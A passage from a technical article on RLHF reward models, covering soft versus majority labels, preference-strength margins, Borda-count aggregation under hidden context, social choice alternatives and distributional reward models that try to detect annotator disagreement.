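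One plausible reason for the below-chance scores is that people usually react strongly and in opposite ways only when the two responses differ a lot, such as a refusal and a full answer. A reward model that has learned to favor one of those styles will score the two responses far apart. Results from another type of model, which the researchers trained on the aggregated labels to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings directly, fit this explanation. The average gap between its predicted ratings for the two responses was 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 0.86 on ties and 1.22 on diverging pairs, rising to 1.34 on the pairs that divided people most sharply.

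Having only four votes per pair may slightly exaggerate the failure to detect disagreement. If 75% of a population prefers A, MultiPref's four annotators will all pick the same response 32% of the time, so some of the "agreed" pairs would turn out to be disputed if more people voted. These mislabeled pairs push AUROC toward 0.5 and would hide a modest ability to detect disagreement. But they can't fully explain the failure, because reward models that also predict a variance did better than chance with the same labels.

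The single score is not the only cause of this problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested a language model as a judge, which reads both responses together and can declare a tie. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner for 73.8% of pairs where annotators disagreed, about the same as the 73.1% for pairs where they agreed on a winner. It named a winner for only 42.6% of ties, so it did use the tie option when responses were similar in quality.

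### Hard and soft labels compared

Fang and colleagues provide a more direct test of what majority labels do to calibration. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the same pairs with either vote shares or majority labels, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They then measured Brier scores on two benchmarks. RewardBench consists mostly of pairs in which one response is clearly better, while PPE-P consists of people's votes between chatbot answers. The results for models trained on MultiPref were as follows (lower is better):

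| Model size | RewardBench, soft labels | RewardBench, hard labels | PPE-P, soft labels | PPE-P, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.264 | 0.310 | 0.248 | 0.288 |
| 3 billion | 0.209 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| 8 billion | 0.203 | 0.244 | 0.234 | 0.275 |

A model that always answered 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25. On PPE-P, all three models trained on hard labels did worse than that, and all three trained on soft labels did slightly better.

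The accuracy figures show that the hard-label models' problem on PPE-P was mainly overconfidence. Both kinds of model picked the response people preferred between 55% and 61% of the time. If a model is right 60% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, its Brier score is 0.28. If it is equally accurate but always reports 60%, its score is 0.24. These scores are close to the actual results for hard and soft labels, respectively.

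The 3-billion-parameter model is an exception on RewardBench, where hard labels improved the Brier score from 0.209 to 0.194. The hard-label model was also more accurate there, at 75.9% compared with 71.7%, and on a benchmark with clear answers, high confidence adds little to the Brier score when the model ranks the responses correctly. But it's hard to conclude much from this, because at 8 billion parameters the soft-label model was more accurate, at 72.6% compared with 69.0%. The advantage of soft labels on PPE-P appears at all three sizes. PPE-P is also more relevant for calibration to the vote share, because a model minimizes its expected Brier score on individual votes by predicting the share of people who would choose each response.

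Results from the other datasets are mostly similar. With HelpSteer3, hard labels worsened the 3-billion-parameter model's Brier score from 0.169 to 0.178 on RewardBench and from 0.267 to 0.285 on PPE-P. They also worsened the 1-billion-parameter model's scores on both benchmarks. The HelpSteer2 results are less clear. With the 8-billion-parameter model, hard labels did worse on RewardBench (0.141 compared with 0.130) but better on PPE-P (0.235 compared with 0.248). With the 1-billion-parameter model, they did slightly better on RewardBench and equally well on PPE-P. NVIDIA had already removed many disputed pairs from HelpSteer2, so the two kinds of label probably differed less.

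Soft labels do much better on a fourth dataset, PersonalLLM, but its preferences come from ten reward models, so the result is weaker evidence about human disagreement.

The benefit of soft labels may be greater than these figures show. Fang and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each response and, for both models, discarded every pair that came out exactly even, such as a 2–2 split among MultiPref's four annotators. Soft labels differ most from single-winner labels on these pairs. However, the study compares the models' overall calibration and doesn't test whether soft labels produce smaller margins on disputed pairs in particular. Margins were smaller with soft labels in general, as they were when the MultiPref experiment switched from majority labels to all votes.

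### Using the strength of a preference

Many datasets record how much better an annotator found the preferred response, and several methods use this information to adjust the margin while keeping a single score. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set out the main ones. The table adds the margin at which training on a single pair would stop, which follows from setting each gradient to zero:

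| Method | Loss when A is preferred | Settings, from strongest to weakest preference | Margin at which training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | −ln σ(z) | none | never stops |
| Margin term (Llama 2) | −ln σ(z − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 | never stops |
| Weighted loss (HelpSteer2) | −m × ln σ(z) | m = 3, 2, 1 | never stops |
| Soft labels by strength | −p × ln σ(z) − (1 − p) × ln σ(−z) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | 2.94, 1.73, 1.10, 0.62 |

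Meta's margin term, m, makes the model put a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is strong. With m = 3, a pair whose score gap is already 3 gets the same gradient, −0.5, as a pair with m = 0 and no gap. But the weakest preferences have m = 0, so they get the standard loss, which doesn't keep their gaps small. NVIDIA's weighting has a similar limitation, because it makes training widen the gap faster for strong preferences than for slight ones but sets no end point for either.

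Meta later went further in the same direction. Liu and colleagues report that the company collected four levels of preference for Llama 3, then merged the top two and discarded the rest. The discarded pairs could have taught the model to recognize small margins.

Soft labels based on strength do set an end point for each level, but the numbers are hard to choose. Afsharrad and colleagues call them arbitrary, because no theory of how people use the rating scale connects "slightly better" to 0.65 or any other value. Liu and colleagues suggest defining the levels in the annotators' instructions, so that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response.

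This asks annotators to forecast other people's opinions instead of giving their own, and the two can differ a lot. If everyone finds A slightly better than B, everyone would vote for A, but a label of 0.75 would train the model to predict that a quarter of people prefer B. Or an annotator may find A much better while knowing that many people would disagree. The method works only if annotators can estimate the split, and people are likely to overestimate how many others share their tastes.

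A squared loss limits the margin without any strength ratings. Raheja and Pochhi describe its use in Identity Preference Optimization, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. The margin z measures how far training has shifted the policy's probabilities toward one response and away from the other. The loss is (z − 1)², so training stops at a margin of 1 even with a hard label. With majority labels, however, a 3–2 split and a unanimous vote have the same target. Keeping the individual votes in the data gives the 3–2 split a target of 0.2, the average of three votes for a margin of 1 and two for −1, while the unanimous vote keeps a target of 1.

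Other methods set a separate margin for each pair without asking annotators to rate how strong their preference is. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgments about which of two preferences is stronger, and *APLOT* (2025) uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for comparing distributions.

*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) takes the margin from the reward model itself. The model scores dialogue by chatbots playing fictional characters and can still generate text alongside its scalar head. The required margin is the log-probability it gives the chosen response minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one. If the chosen response is 20 times as probable, the loss becomes −ln σ(z − 3.0), since ln 20 is about 3.0. If the rejected response is more probable, the required margin is negative, so a label that may be mistaken has less effect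 on training.

The full system ranked responses 13% better than a standard Bradley-Terry model, but it also added training data selected from unlabeled dialogues, so the adaptive margin may account for only part of the gain. The approach has a weakness on disputed pairs because it measures how strongly the model favors one response, and the MultiPref results suggest that models favor one response just as strongly when people disagree.

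Afsharrad and colleagues propose the most systematic alternative, ordinal regression, which learns from the data how large a margin each verdict implies. Thresholds divide the range of possible margins into zones, one for each verdict from "B is much better" to "A is much better", with a zone for ties in the middle. The probability of a verdict is the chance that the margin, plus logistic noise, lands in its zone:

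P(verdict) = σ(upper threshold − z) − σ(lower threshold − z)

Training adjusts the thresholds along with the scores, so developers don't have to guess how large a score gap counts as "slightly better". On held-out data, the predicted verdict was within one level of the annotator's about 85% of the time. This test is lenient because it counts "slightly better" as a match for "better", but the result shows that a single score can capture a good deal about the strength of individual preferences.

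The method still needs regularization. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair falls in the right zone, the loss never reaches a minimum, because multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same factor can keep reducing it.

Ordinal regression also can't represent a sharply divided population. Suppose the thresholds are at −3, −1, 1 and 3, and half of the annotators find A much better while the other half find B much better. The best-fitting margin is zero, where the model predicts a tie 46% of the time and gives the two "much better" verdicts a combined probability of less than 10%, although every annotator chose one of them.

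## What the score measures when people want different things

A trained reward model gives every response a score even when annotators are sharply divided, so the score has to combine their preferences somehow. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the score does not, in general, estimate average utility, meaning how much people value the response on average. They studied hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's income, the instructions they were following or random lapses of judgment.

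### Ranking by Borda count

When there is hidden context, standard training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. If 70% of people prefer it to one alternative and 50% prefer it to the only other one, its Borda count is 60%.

The result follows from the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss, which for a single pair is the predicted preference minus the vote share. A response that appears in several pairs still has only one score, so its gradients add up. Training stops when they cancel out:

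sum of predicted preferences for A over each other response = sum of actual vote shares for A over each other response

Suppose A had a higher Borda count than B but not a higher score. The model would then predict that A does no better than B against any third response and that at most 50% of people prefer A to B, so A's predicted total couldn't exceed B's. But the predicted totals equal the actual ones, and A's actual total is higher, so A must have the higher score.

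The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses is compared equally often, and that the model can give each response any score. Real training only approximates these conditions. If a prompt has two responses, the Borda count is the vote share, so the majority's choice gets the higher score.

### Strong and weak preferences

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer response A, which is worth 1 to them, while B is worth 0. The other 40% strongly prefer B, which is worth 10 to them, while A is worth 0. If everyone votes for the response they value more, then:

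average utility of A = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

average utility of B = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

reward margin of A over B = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

The reward model scores A higher, although B's average utility is more than six times as high. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot with mostly high-income users. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Most users then have a little less to read, but a poorer student could be left unaware of how to pay for college.

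The example assumes that people never vote against their own preference. If each person instead chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, those who slightly prefer A would pick it only 73% of the time, while B's supporters would almost always pick B. A would then get 44% of the votes and lose. Inconsistent votes therefore carry some information about how strong a preference is, but they carry less as people become more consistent. If all the utilities were three times as large, A would win again with 57%.

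When people always pick the option they value more, no training method can recover average utility from their comparisons. Suppose everyone values A at 0, while half of them value B at 3 and the other half value it at −1. B is better on average. If the two halves valued B at 1 and −3 instead, A would be better on average, but the vote would still be 50–50.

Average utility isn't obviously the right target either. It makes sense only if a 10 means the same for one person as for another, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The two rankings also agree in many cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they match if people's opinions vary independently and by the same amount around each response's average. The rankings can differ when some responses are more divisive than others.

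### How a third response changes the ranking

Borda count can also depart from majority rule, as another example from the paper shows:

| Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

A has the highest average utility and beats both B and C by 60% to 40%. But B beats C by 90% to 10%, so B's Borda count is 65% and A's is 60%. (The paper also counts each response's comparison with itself as half a win, which changes these figures but not the order.) The best-fitting scores put B about 0.15 above A, so the reward model predicts that 54% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

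Without C in the data, A would have the higher score. Which of two responses scores higher therefore depends partly on which other responses the developer included. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the set of responses shown to annotators and the instructions given to them as part of "ballot design".

Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, A's supporters all prefer B to C. If one in five of them said they preferred C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 59% and A would come first.

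### Majorities that form a cycle

Sometimes no set of scores can even put the majority's choice first in every pair. Suppose the user with the job offer could receive a recommendation to decline, a list of questions or a recommendation to accept, and that three equally large groups rank these as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decline | Questions | Accept |
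| 2 | Questions | Accept | Decline |
| 3 | Accept | Decline | Questions |

Two thirds of people prefer "decline" to the questions, two thirds prefer the questions to "accept", and two thirds prefer "accept" to "decline". No set of scores can match these majorities, because "decline" would have to score higher than the questions, the questions higher than "accept", and "accept" higher than "decline". Each response has a Borda count of 50%, so training gives all three the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair.

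Each group in this example has a clear, consistent ranking. Raheja and Pochhi note that one person's choices can also form a cycle if different qualities decide different comparisons. Data with only two responses per prompt can't show how often either kind of cycle occurs.

### Recovering the groups behind the votes

A developer who knew which groups existed and what each wanted could choose a compromise deliberately. But pairwise votes alone can't identify the groups, at least when each person votes only once and the developer knows nothing else about them. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, using a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. Every pair of responses splits this population 50–50, however strong those tastes are. A population with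 no preferences would split the same way, so collecting more votes wouldn't distinguish the two.

Asking each person to choose the best of three responses can tell these populations apart. Suppose one response gives a firm recommendation, the second gives a mild suggestion and the third only asks questions. Half the people value them at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half at −2, 0 and 2. Choices between any two responses still split 50–50. But when people choose among all three, the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 12% pick the mild suggestion, compared with 33% in an indifferent population.

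The general result comes from econometrics. It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, with only the weights differing between people. It also assumes that choices follow the standard noise model and that the responses vary enough in their features. Under these assumptions, one choice per person is enough if the number of people is unlimited. Knowing the features is probably the hardest requirement to meet for open-ended text.

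*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without such features. It assumes that people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution and tries to recover the correlations, such as whether people who like one response also tend to like another. Infinitely many sets of correlations fit the same pairwise votes, but only one fits people's choices of the best of three responses. The amount of data required by the paper's guarantee grows with the square of the number of responses and the 24th power of 1/γ, where γ is a lower limit on the probability of any ordering of three responses. Since γ can't exceed 1/6, the second factor alone is more than four quintillion. The method may well need far less data in practice, but the guarantee can't be used to estimate how much.

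Repeated questions and an option to abstain answer a narrower question, namely why people disagree about a particular pair. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that all split 50–50 when they have to choose:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person gives a different answer when asked again | People abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
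| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps with firm preferences | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either response | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Ordinary preference data shows only the first column. The difference between the first two columns measures how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. The calculation assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first, since someone who repeats an earlier guess would appear to have a firm preference. The team tested the method only on synthetic data. The method also doesn't show which tastes go together across prompts, so it can't identify groups by itself.

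Knowing who cast each vote helps too. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without this information, a broad class of statistical methods can't reliably estimate how much the reward margin varies between people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* avoids the problem by looking for any set of reward functions that reproduces the vote shares, whether or not the functions match real groups.

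### Several qualities in one number

A single score also combines different qualities of a response, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If the score is the average of helpfulness and harmlessness, a response rated 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness gets 0.6, the same as one rated 0.6 for both.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 separate ratings before it combines them. Five come from the original HelpSteer data and cover general qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Another five, including honesty and truthfulness, come from a dataset that GPT-4 rated. The rest are one safety rating, five ratings for code and three overall quality scores.

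The final score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × q₁ + w₂ × q₂ + … + w₁₉ × q₁₉

Each q is a predicted rating, and each w is a weight that a small additional network computes from the prompt. The team wanted safety to count heavily for a dangerous request and very little for a math problem, which fixed weights can't do. The team also found that most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so it subtracted enough of the verbosity rating from each one to remove the correlation. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its starting parameters.

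That benchmark tests only the final score, so the result doesn't establish that the "honesty" rating actually measures honesty. Separate ratings also don't settle disagreements about priorities. The network learns its weights from pooled preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and it sees only the prompt. Two users who send the same prompt therefore get the same balance between honesty and helpfulness, even if they would weigh the two differently. A developer can inspect the 19 ratings, but a policy trained on the final score receives only the sum. (Some developers keep a separate harm score during policy training.)

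Mixing qualities can be worse when the data doesn't record which one each annotator was judging. In HH-RLHF, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained standard reward models on each kind of label and on both together. They then tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

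| Training labels | Harmful response gets the higher score | Accuracy at picking the more helpful response on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful response higher about seven times as often as the harmlessness model did. In the original data, the prompt usually indicated whether the annotator had judged helpfulness or harmlessness, so the researchers sharpened the conflict by using GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the pairs by the other standard. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism, but the effect in ordinary training could be much smaller.

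### Other ways to combine preferences

Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, offers several alternatives to Borda count. The table applies some of them to the population from the earlier example, in which 60% of people slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. It leaves out the KL penalty and assumes the developer knows everyone's utilities.

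| Rule | How often the policy gives A | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Borda count | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Nash learning | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Match the vote shares | 60% | 0.60 | 4.00 | 1.96 |
| Maximize the worst-off group's utility | 91% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Minimize the largest regret | 9% | 0.09 | 9.09 | 3.69 |
| Maximize average utility | 0% | 0 | 10 | 4.00 |

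*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes training a single policy for the worst-off group:

maximize: (lowest average reward of any group) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

This protects minorities, but it can give a small group a lot of power. The policy in the example would still produce A 91% of the time if A's supporters were only 1% of the population. B's supporters would lose most of what they could have had, because A's supporters can never get more than 1.

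Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimize regret, the gap between what a group gets and what it would get from a policy trained for it alone. In the example, this reverses the outcome and mostly gives B. Their method estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each group, trains a separate policy for each group on votes weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. It then combines the policies into one. This requires several language models, and the groups it finds are only as reliable as the data used to identify them. Both rules also require comparing utilities between groups, which is possible from votes only with assumptions about noise.

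Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies, so it doesn't need scores. It looks for a policy whose responses no other policy can beat more than half the time. In the job-offer cycle, that policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time. In the earlier table with responses A, B and C, it always chooses A, which wins both of its comparisons, whereas Borda count chooses B. But the method uses only vote shares, so it doesn't account for the strong preferences of the 40% who want B. It also requires a model that compares two responses directly, and its optimization is harder than maximizing one score.

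Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility such methods can lose. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and each person votes according to their own Bradley-Terry model. The parameter s measures how consistently people vote for the option they value more. At s = 5, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 picks A 99.3% of the time.

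If each person provides only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least:

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

For s = 5 this is about 2.5, so every method achieves only about 40% of the possible average utility for some population. The bound rises with s because the strength of preferences is harder to infer from more consistent votes. Without a limit on KL, Nash learning matches this bound, while the distortion of standard RLHF is at least about s for large s. With a limit on KL, the distortion of Nash learning stays at about s/2, but that of RLHF can grow exponentially with s, or become unbounded if the developer samples the two responses in a correlated way. These are worst cases, so they don't show that Nash learning would satisfy typical users better.

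### Whether one model has to compromise

A developer could reply that a shared model has to compromise, and that Borda count is a reasonable way to do it. It weights every vote equally, and nobody can gain influence by claiming to care more. No rule in the table gives both groups everything they want, so some people losing out doesn't by itself show that the score is wrong.

But a shared model can still give different people different answers. The college-admissions chatbot could ask about a student's finances, so that this hidden context becomes part of the prompt. For the job offer, one response could contain both a recommendation and questions. Developers could also let users choose among policies, although *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* warns that extreme personalization can create echo chambers.

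The reply also doesn't justify choosing the compromise by default. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that a developer could first train a model to predict the vote share for every pair, then decide separately how to combine the shares. Options include Borda count and the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. Changing the rule wouldn't require new votes or a new prediction model, but no rule that uses only these shares can guarantee the highest average utility.

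## Reward models that also predict disagreement

A 60% vote share can come from a sharply divided population or a nearly indifferent one, and a single score can't show which. Distributional reward models try to distinguish these cases by predicting a spread of scores for each response. A wider spread is supposed to mean that people disagree more about the response's value. These models differ in how they describe the spread and in what data they need to learn it.

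### A mean and a variance

One design gives each response a normal distribution of scores, or bell curve, following a model of human comparisons that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Unlike a standard reward model, it has two output heads. One produces the mean score, μ, and the other produces the variance, σ². (In this section, σ is a standard deviation, not the logistic function.)

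To predict a choice between responses A and B, the model in effect draws one score from each curve and picks the response with the higher draw. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, with mean μA − μB and variance σA² + σB², so:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x. If the two means differ by 1, the model predicts a 76–24 split when both standard deviations are 1, and a 59–41 split when both are 3. Training uses the same loss as before, with this probability in place of the Bradley-Terry one.

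The second output lets the model fit some vote shares that no single score can. In the earlier example, 95% of people preferred A*, a lightly edited version of A, to A, but only about 60% preferred A* to B. Bradley-Terry scores predicted 97% for the comparison with B. A mean-and-variance model can lower that prediction to 64% by giving B a standard deviation of 1 and both versions of A a standard deviation of 0.05.

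But this fit makes B look divisive and A uncontroversial, although the same people disagree about both. This comes from assuming that the two draws are independent. If all three responses had a standard deviation of 1, A* would need a much higher mean to beat A 95% of the time, and the prediction for A* over B would return to 97%.

### Why votes on pairs don't determine the spread

Fang and colleagues prove that pairwise votes leave the scale of this model undetermined. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number, c, gives:

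(cμA − cμB) / √(c²σA² + c²σB²) = (μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²)

The c cancels, so the predictions and the loss stay the same. Adding a constant to every mean changes nothing either.

A single c for the whole dataset would do little harm, since it wouldn't change which of two responses has the wider spread. But annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so c can also differ for each prompt. Doubling the spread on one prompt and halving it on another would leave every prediction unchanged, so the votes alone aren't enough to tell which prompt divides people more.

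A single pair reveals even less. The 60–40 split on the job offer requires (μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²) to be 0.253, and very different values satisfy that:

| Gap between means | σA | σB | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1 | 1 | Similar responses, mild disagreement about both |
| 1.79 | 5 | 5 | Larger gap, strong disagreement about both |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 | Disagreement about B only |

More responses per prompt would help. Once the developer fixes a zero point and a unit, n responses leave 2n − 2 unknowns, and votes on every pair provide n(n − 1)/2 vote shares for finding them. A prompt therefore needs at least four responses, with votes on all six pairs, but many datasets have only two responses per prompt.

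A reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, which restricts the means and variances it can assign, but this doesn't guarantee a useful variance. When Fang and colleagues trained a plain mean-and-variance model on HelpSteer2, its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the standard deviations added little information to the means.

### Two quality thresholds

Their solution is to add information about each response on its own. Suppose people also judge whether a response clears a low bar ("acceptable") and a high bar ("good"). Call the bars τ₁ and τ₂, and let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of people for whom the response clears them. In the normal model:

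q₁ = Φ((μ − τ₁) / σ)

q₂ = Φ((μ − τ₂) / σ)

These are two equations with two unknowns. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then μ − τ₁ = σz₁ and μ − τ₂ = σz₂, and subtracting the second from the first gives:

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1, and response A to the job-offer question clears the low bar for 85% of people and the high bar for 40%. Then z₁ is 1.036 and z₂ is −0.253, so σ is 2/1.289, or 1.55, and μ is −1 + 1.55 × 1.036, or 0.61. If response B clears the bars for 55% and 35%, the same steps give a mean of −0.51 and a standard deviation of 3.91. B has a much wider spread because fewer people place it between the bars. With these values, the preference formula predicts that 60% of people prefer A.

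Real datasets rarely contain such judgments, so Fang and colleagues generated them with models. They scored every response with either an existing reward model, Skywork, or one of two DeepSeek language models that rated six qualities from 1 to 10. They then set the bars at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores, which put each response in one of three classes. The full loss is:

loss = preference loss on vote shares + 0.1 × (−ln of the predicted probability of the response's class)

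For response A, the predicted probabilities of the bottom, middle and top classes would be 15%, 45% and 40%.

These are results for 3-billion-parameter models, with thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Training data and model | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier score | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, single score | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, mean and variance | 73.2% | 0.201 | 57.7% | 0.242 |
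| MultiPref, with thresholds | 80.4% | 0.167 | 58.2% | 0.239 |
| HelpSteer3, single score | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, mean and variance | 78.7% | 0.168 | 60.3% | 0.264 |
| HelpSteer3, with thresholds | 83.8% | 0.141 | 61.4% | 0.246 |

All six models trained on vote shares. The thresholds clearly helped on RewardBench, whose pairs are clear-cut. On the human votes in PPE-P, they improved calibration after training on HelpSteer3, but the single score was slightly better after training on MultiPref. The other models had no access to the Skywork or DeepSeek judgments, so part of the gain may come from learning a stronger model's ratings of each response.

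The source of the labels matters even more for interpreting the variance. The identification proof assumes that each threshold label reflects a draw from the same distribution as people's reactions. That was true in the simulation, where the method recovered both the means and the standard deviations. In the real experiments, a single judge model assigned each response to one class. The extra loss term therefore favors a narrow spread whenever that class is easy to predict, even if people are deeply divided, so the resulting variance may partly measure how predictable the judge is.

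### Learning from graded votes and ratings

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models can't detect diverging preferences. They then built a mean-and-variance model that learns only from human judgments, including the strength of each preference. If the rewards drawn for the two responses differ by less than 0.5, the predicted verdict is a tie. A difference of 0.5 to 1.5 means "slightly better", and anything larger means "significantly better". The model computes a probability for each verdict, and training minimizes the KL divergence between these probabilities and the shares of annotators who gave each verdict.

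The fixed cutoffs also solve the problem of scale, because doubling every mean and standard deviation would change the predicted share of ties and therefore the loss. But using them requires assuming that "slightly better" covers the same range of differences for every person and every prompt. It is also still impossible to tell from the verdicts on a single pair which response causes the disagreement.

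The team also dropped the assumption of independent draws during training. It replaced the variance of the difference with σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB, where the correlation, ρ, rises with the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. To find disputed pairs, it computed:

|μA − μB| − λ(σA + σB)

A low value means that the spreads are wide compared with the gap between the means. The team chose λ using 500 separate pairs.

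For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the share of annotators who would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. The score is the average predicted rating. The measure of disagreement is the predicted share of 1s multiplied by the predicted share of 5s, so it is high only if both shares are large.

The table shows how often each model picked the response that an annotator preferred, and its AUROC for finding pairs on which each response had at least one strong supporter:

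| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded votes | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The "winners only" model uses the loss that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences. Fang and colleagues' plain mean-and-variance model, trained on vote shares, was about as accurate as a model that predicts a single score, so the formula itself probably doesn't cause the "winners only" model's poor accuracy.

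The two models that Zhang and colleagues designed detect disagreement modestly better than chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5, with little or no loss of accuracy. Suppose 15% of pairs are sharply disputed, as in HelpSteer2, and the disagreement scores of disputed and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width. If a detector with an AUROC of 0.648 flagged the top 10% of pairs, it would catch only about a fifth of the disputed ones, and about 70% of the pairs it flagged would be false alarms. Each test set had only about 70 sharply disputed pairs, so each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.075. That makes the AUROC of 0.582 barely distinguishable from chance, and the classifier's lead on HelpSteer2 could be luck.

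### A full distribution from pairwise labels

A normal distribution has one peak, so it can't represent opinions of a response that half of people love and half hate. The rating classifier can, but it needs several ratings per response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a way to learn a distribution over ratings from ordinary preference pairs.

The model is a language model without any new head. After it reads a prompt and a response, the method takes the probabilities that it assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as the next token and rescales them to add up to 1. The probability that A beats B is then:

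P(A preferred to B) = sum over ratings s of P(A gets s) × P(B gets less than s)

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability for the preferred response. For later use, the average predicted rating serves as the reward.

A distribution over ratings can represent disagreement, but pairwise labels don't determine that distribution, just as they don't determine a variance. Suppose the training data contains many single votes on the job-offer pair, 60% of them for A. The loss is lowest when the model gives A a 60% chance of the higher rating and B a 40% chance. The model could do this by always rating A as 5, while giving B a 60% chance of a 1 and a 40% chance of a 9. The loss would be the same if B's ratings were 4 and 6, which would suggest near-indifference, or if B always got a 5 and A had the extreme ratings.

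If the data has only one vote per pair, training does not push the model to learn a spread of scores, because the loss keeps falling as the winner's probability shifts toward a score of 9 and the loser's toward 1. The 130,000 training examples came mainly from two public datasets that name one winner per pair.

To give the ratings a fixed meaning, the team labeled responses as bad, normal or good and trained the model to rate them in the ranges 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, respectively. These boundaries serve much the same purpose as Fang and colleagues' two thresholds. For general topics, a model assigned the labels, with some manual correction.

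The method did improve accuracy. Replacing its loss with the Bradley-Terry loss in the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered benchmark scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points. Quality labels also cut the expected calibration error on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2%. But that test compared the predicted quality level with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified, so it measures calibration to correctness and doesn't test whether the predicted spread matches people's disagreement.

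### Sets of reward functions

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues represent disagreement with a small set of complete reward functions instead of a spread of scores. Each function scores every response and has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For any two responses A and B, the goal is for the total weight of the functions that score A above B to match the share of annotators who prefer A.

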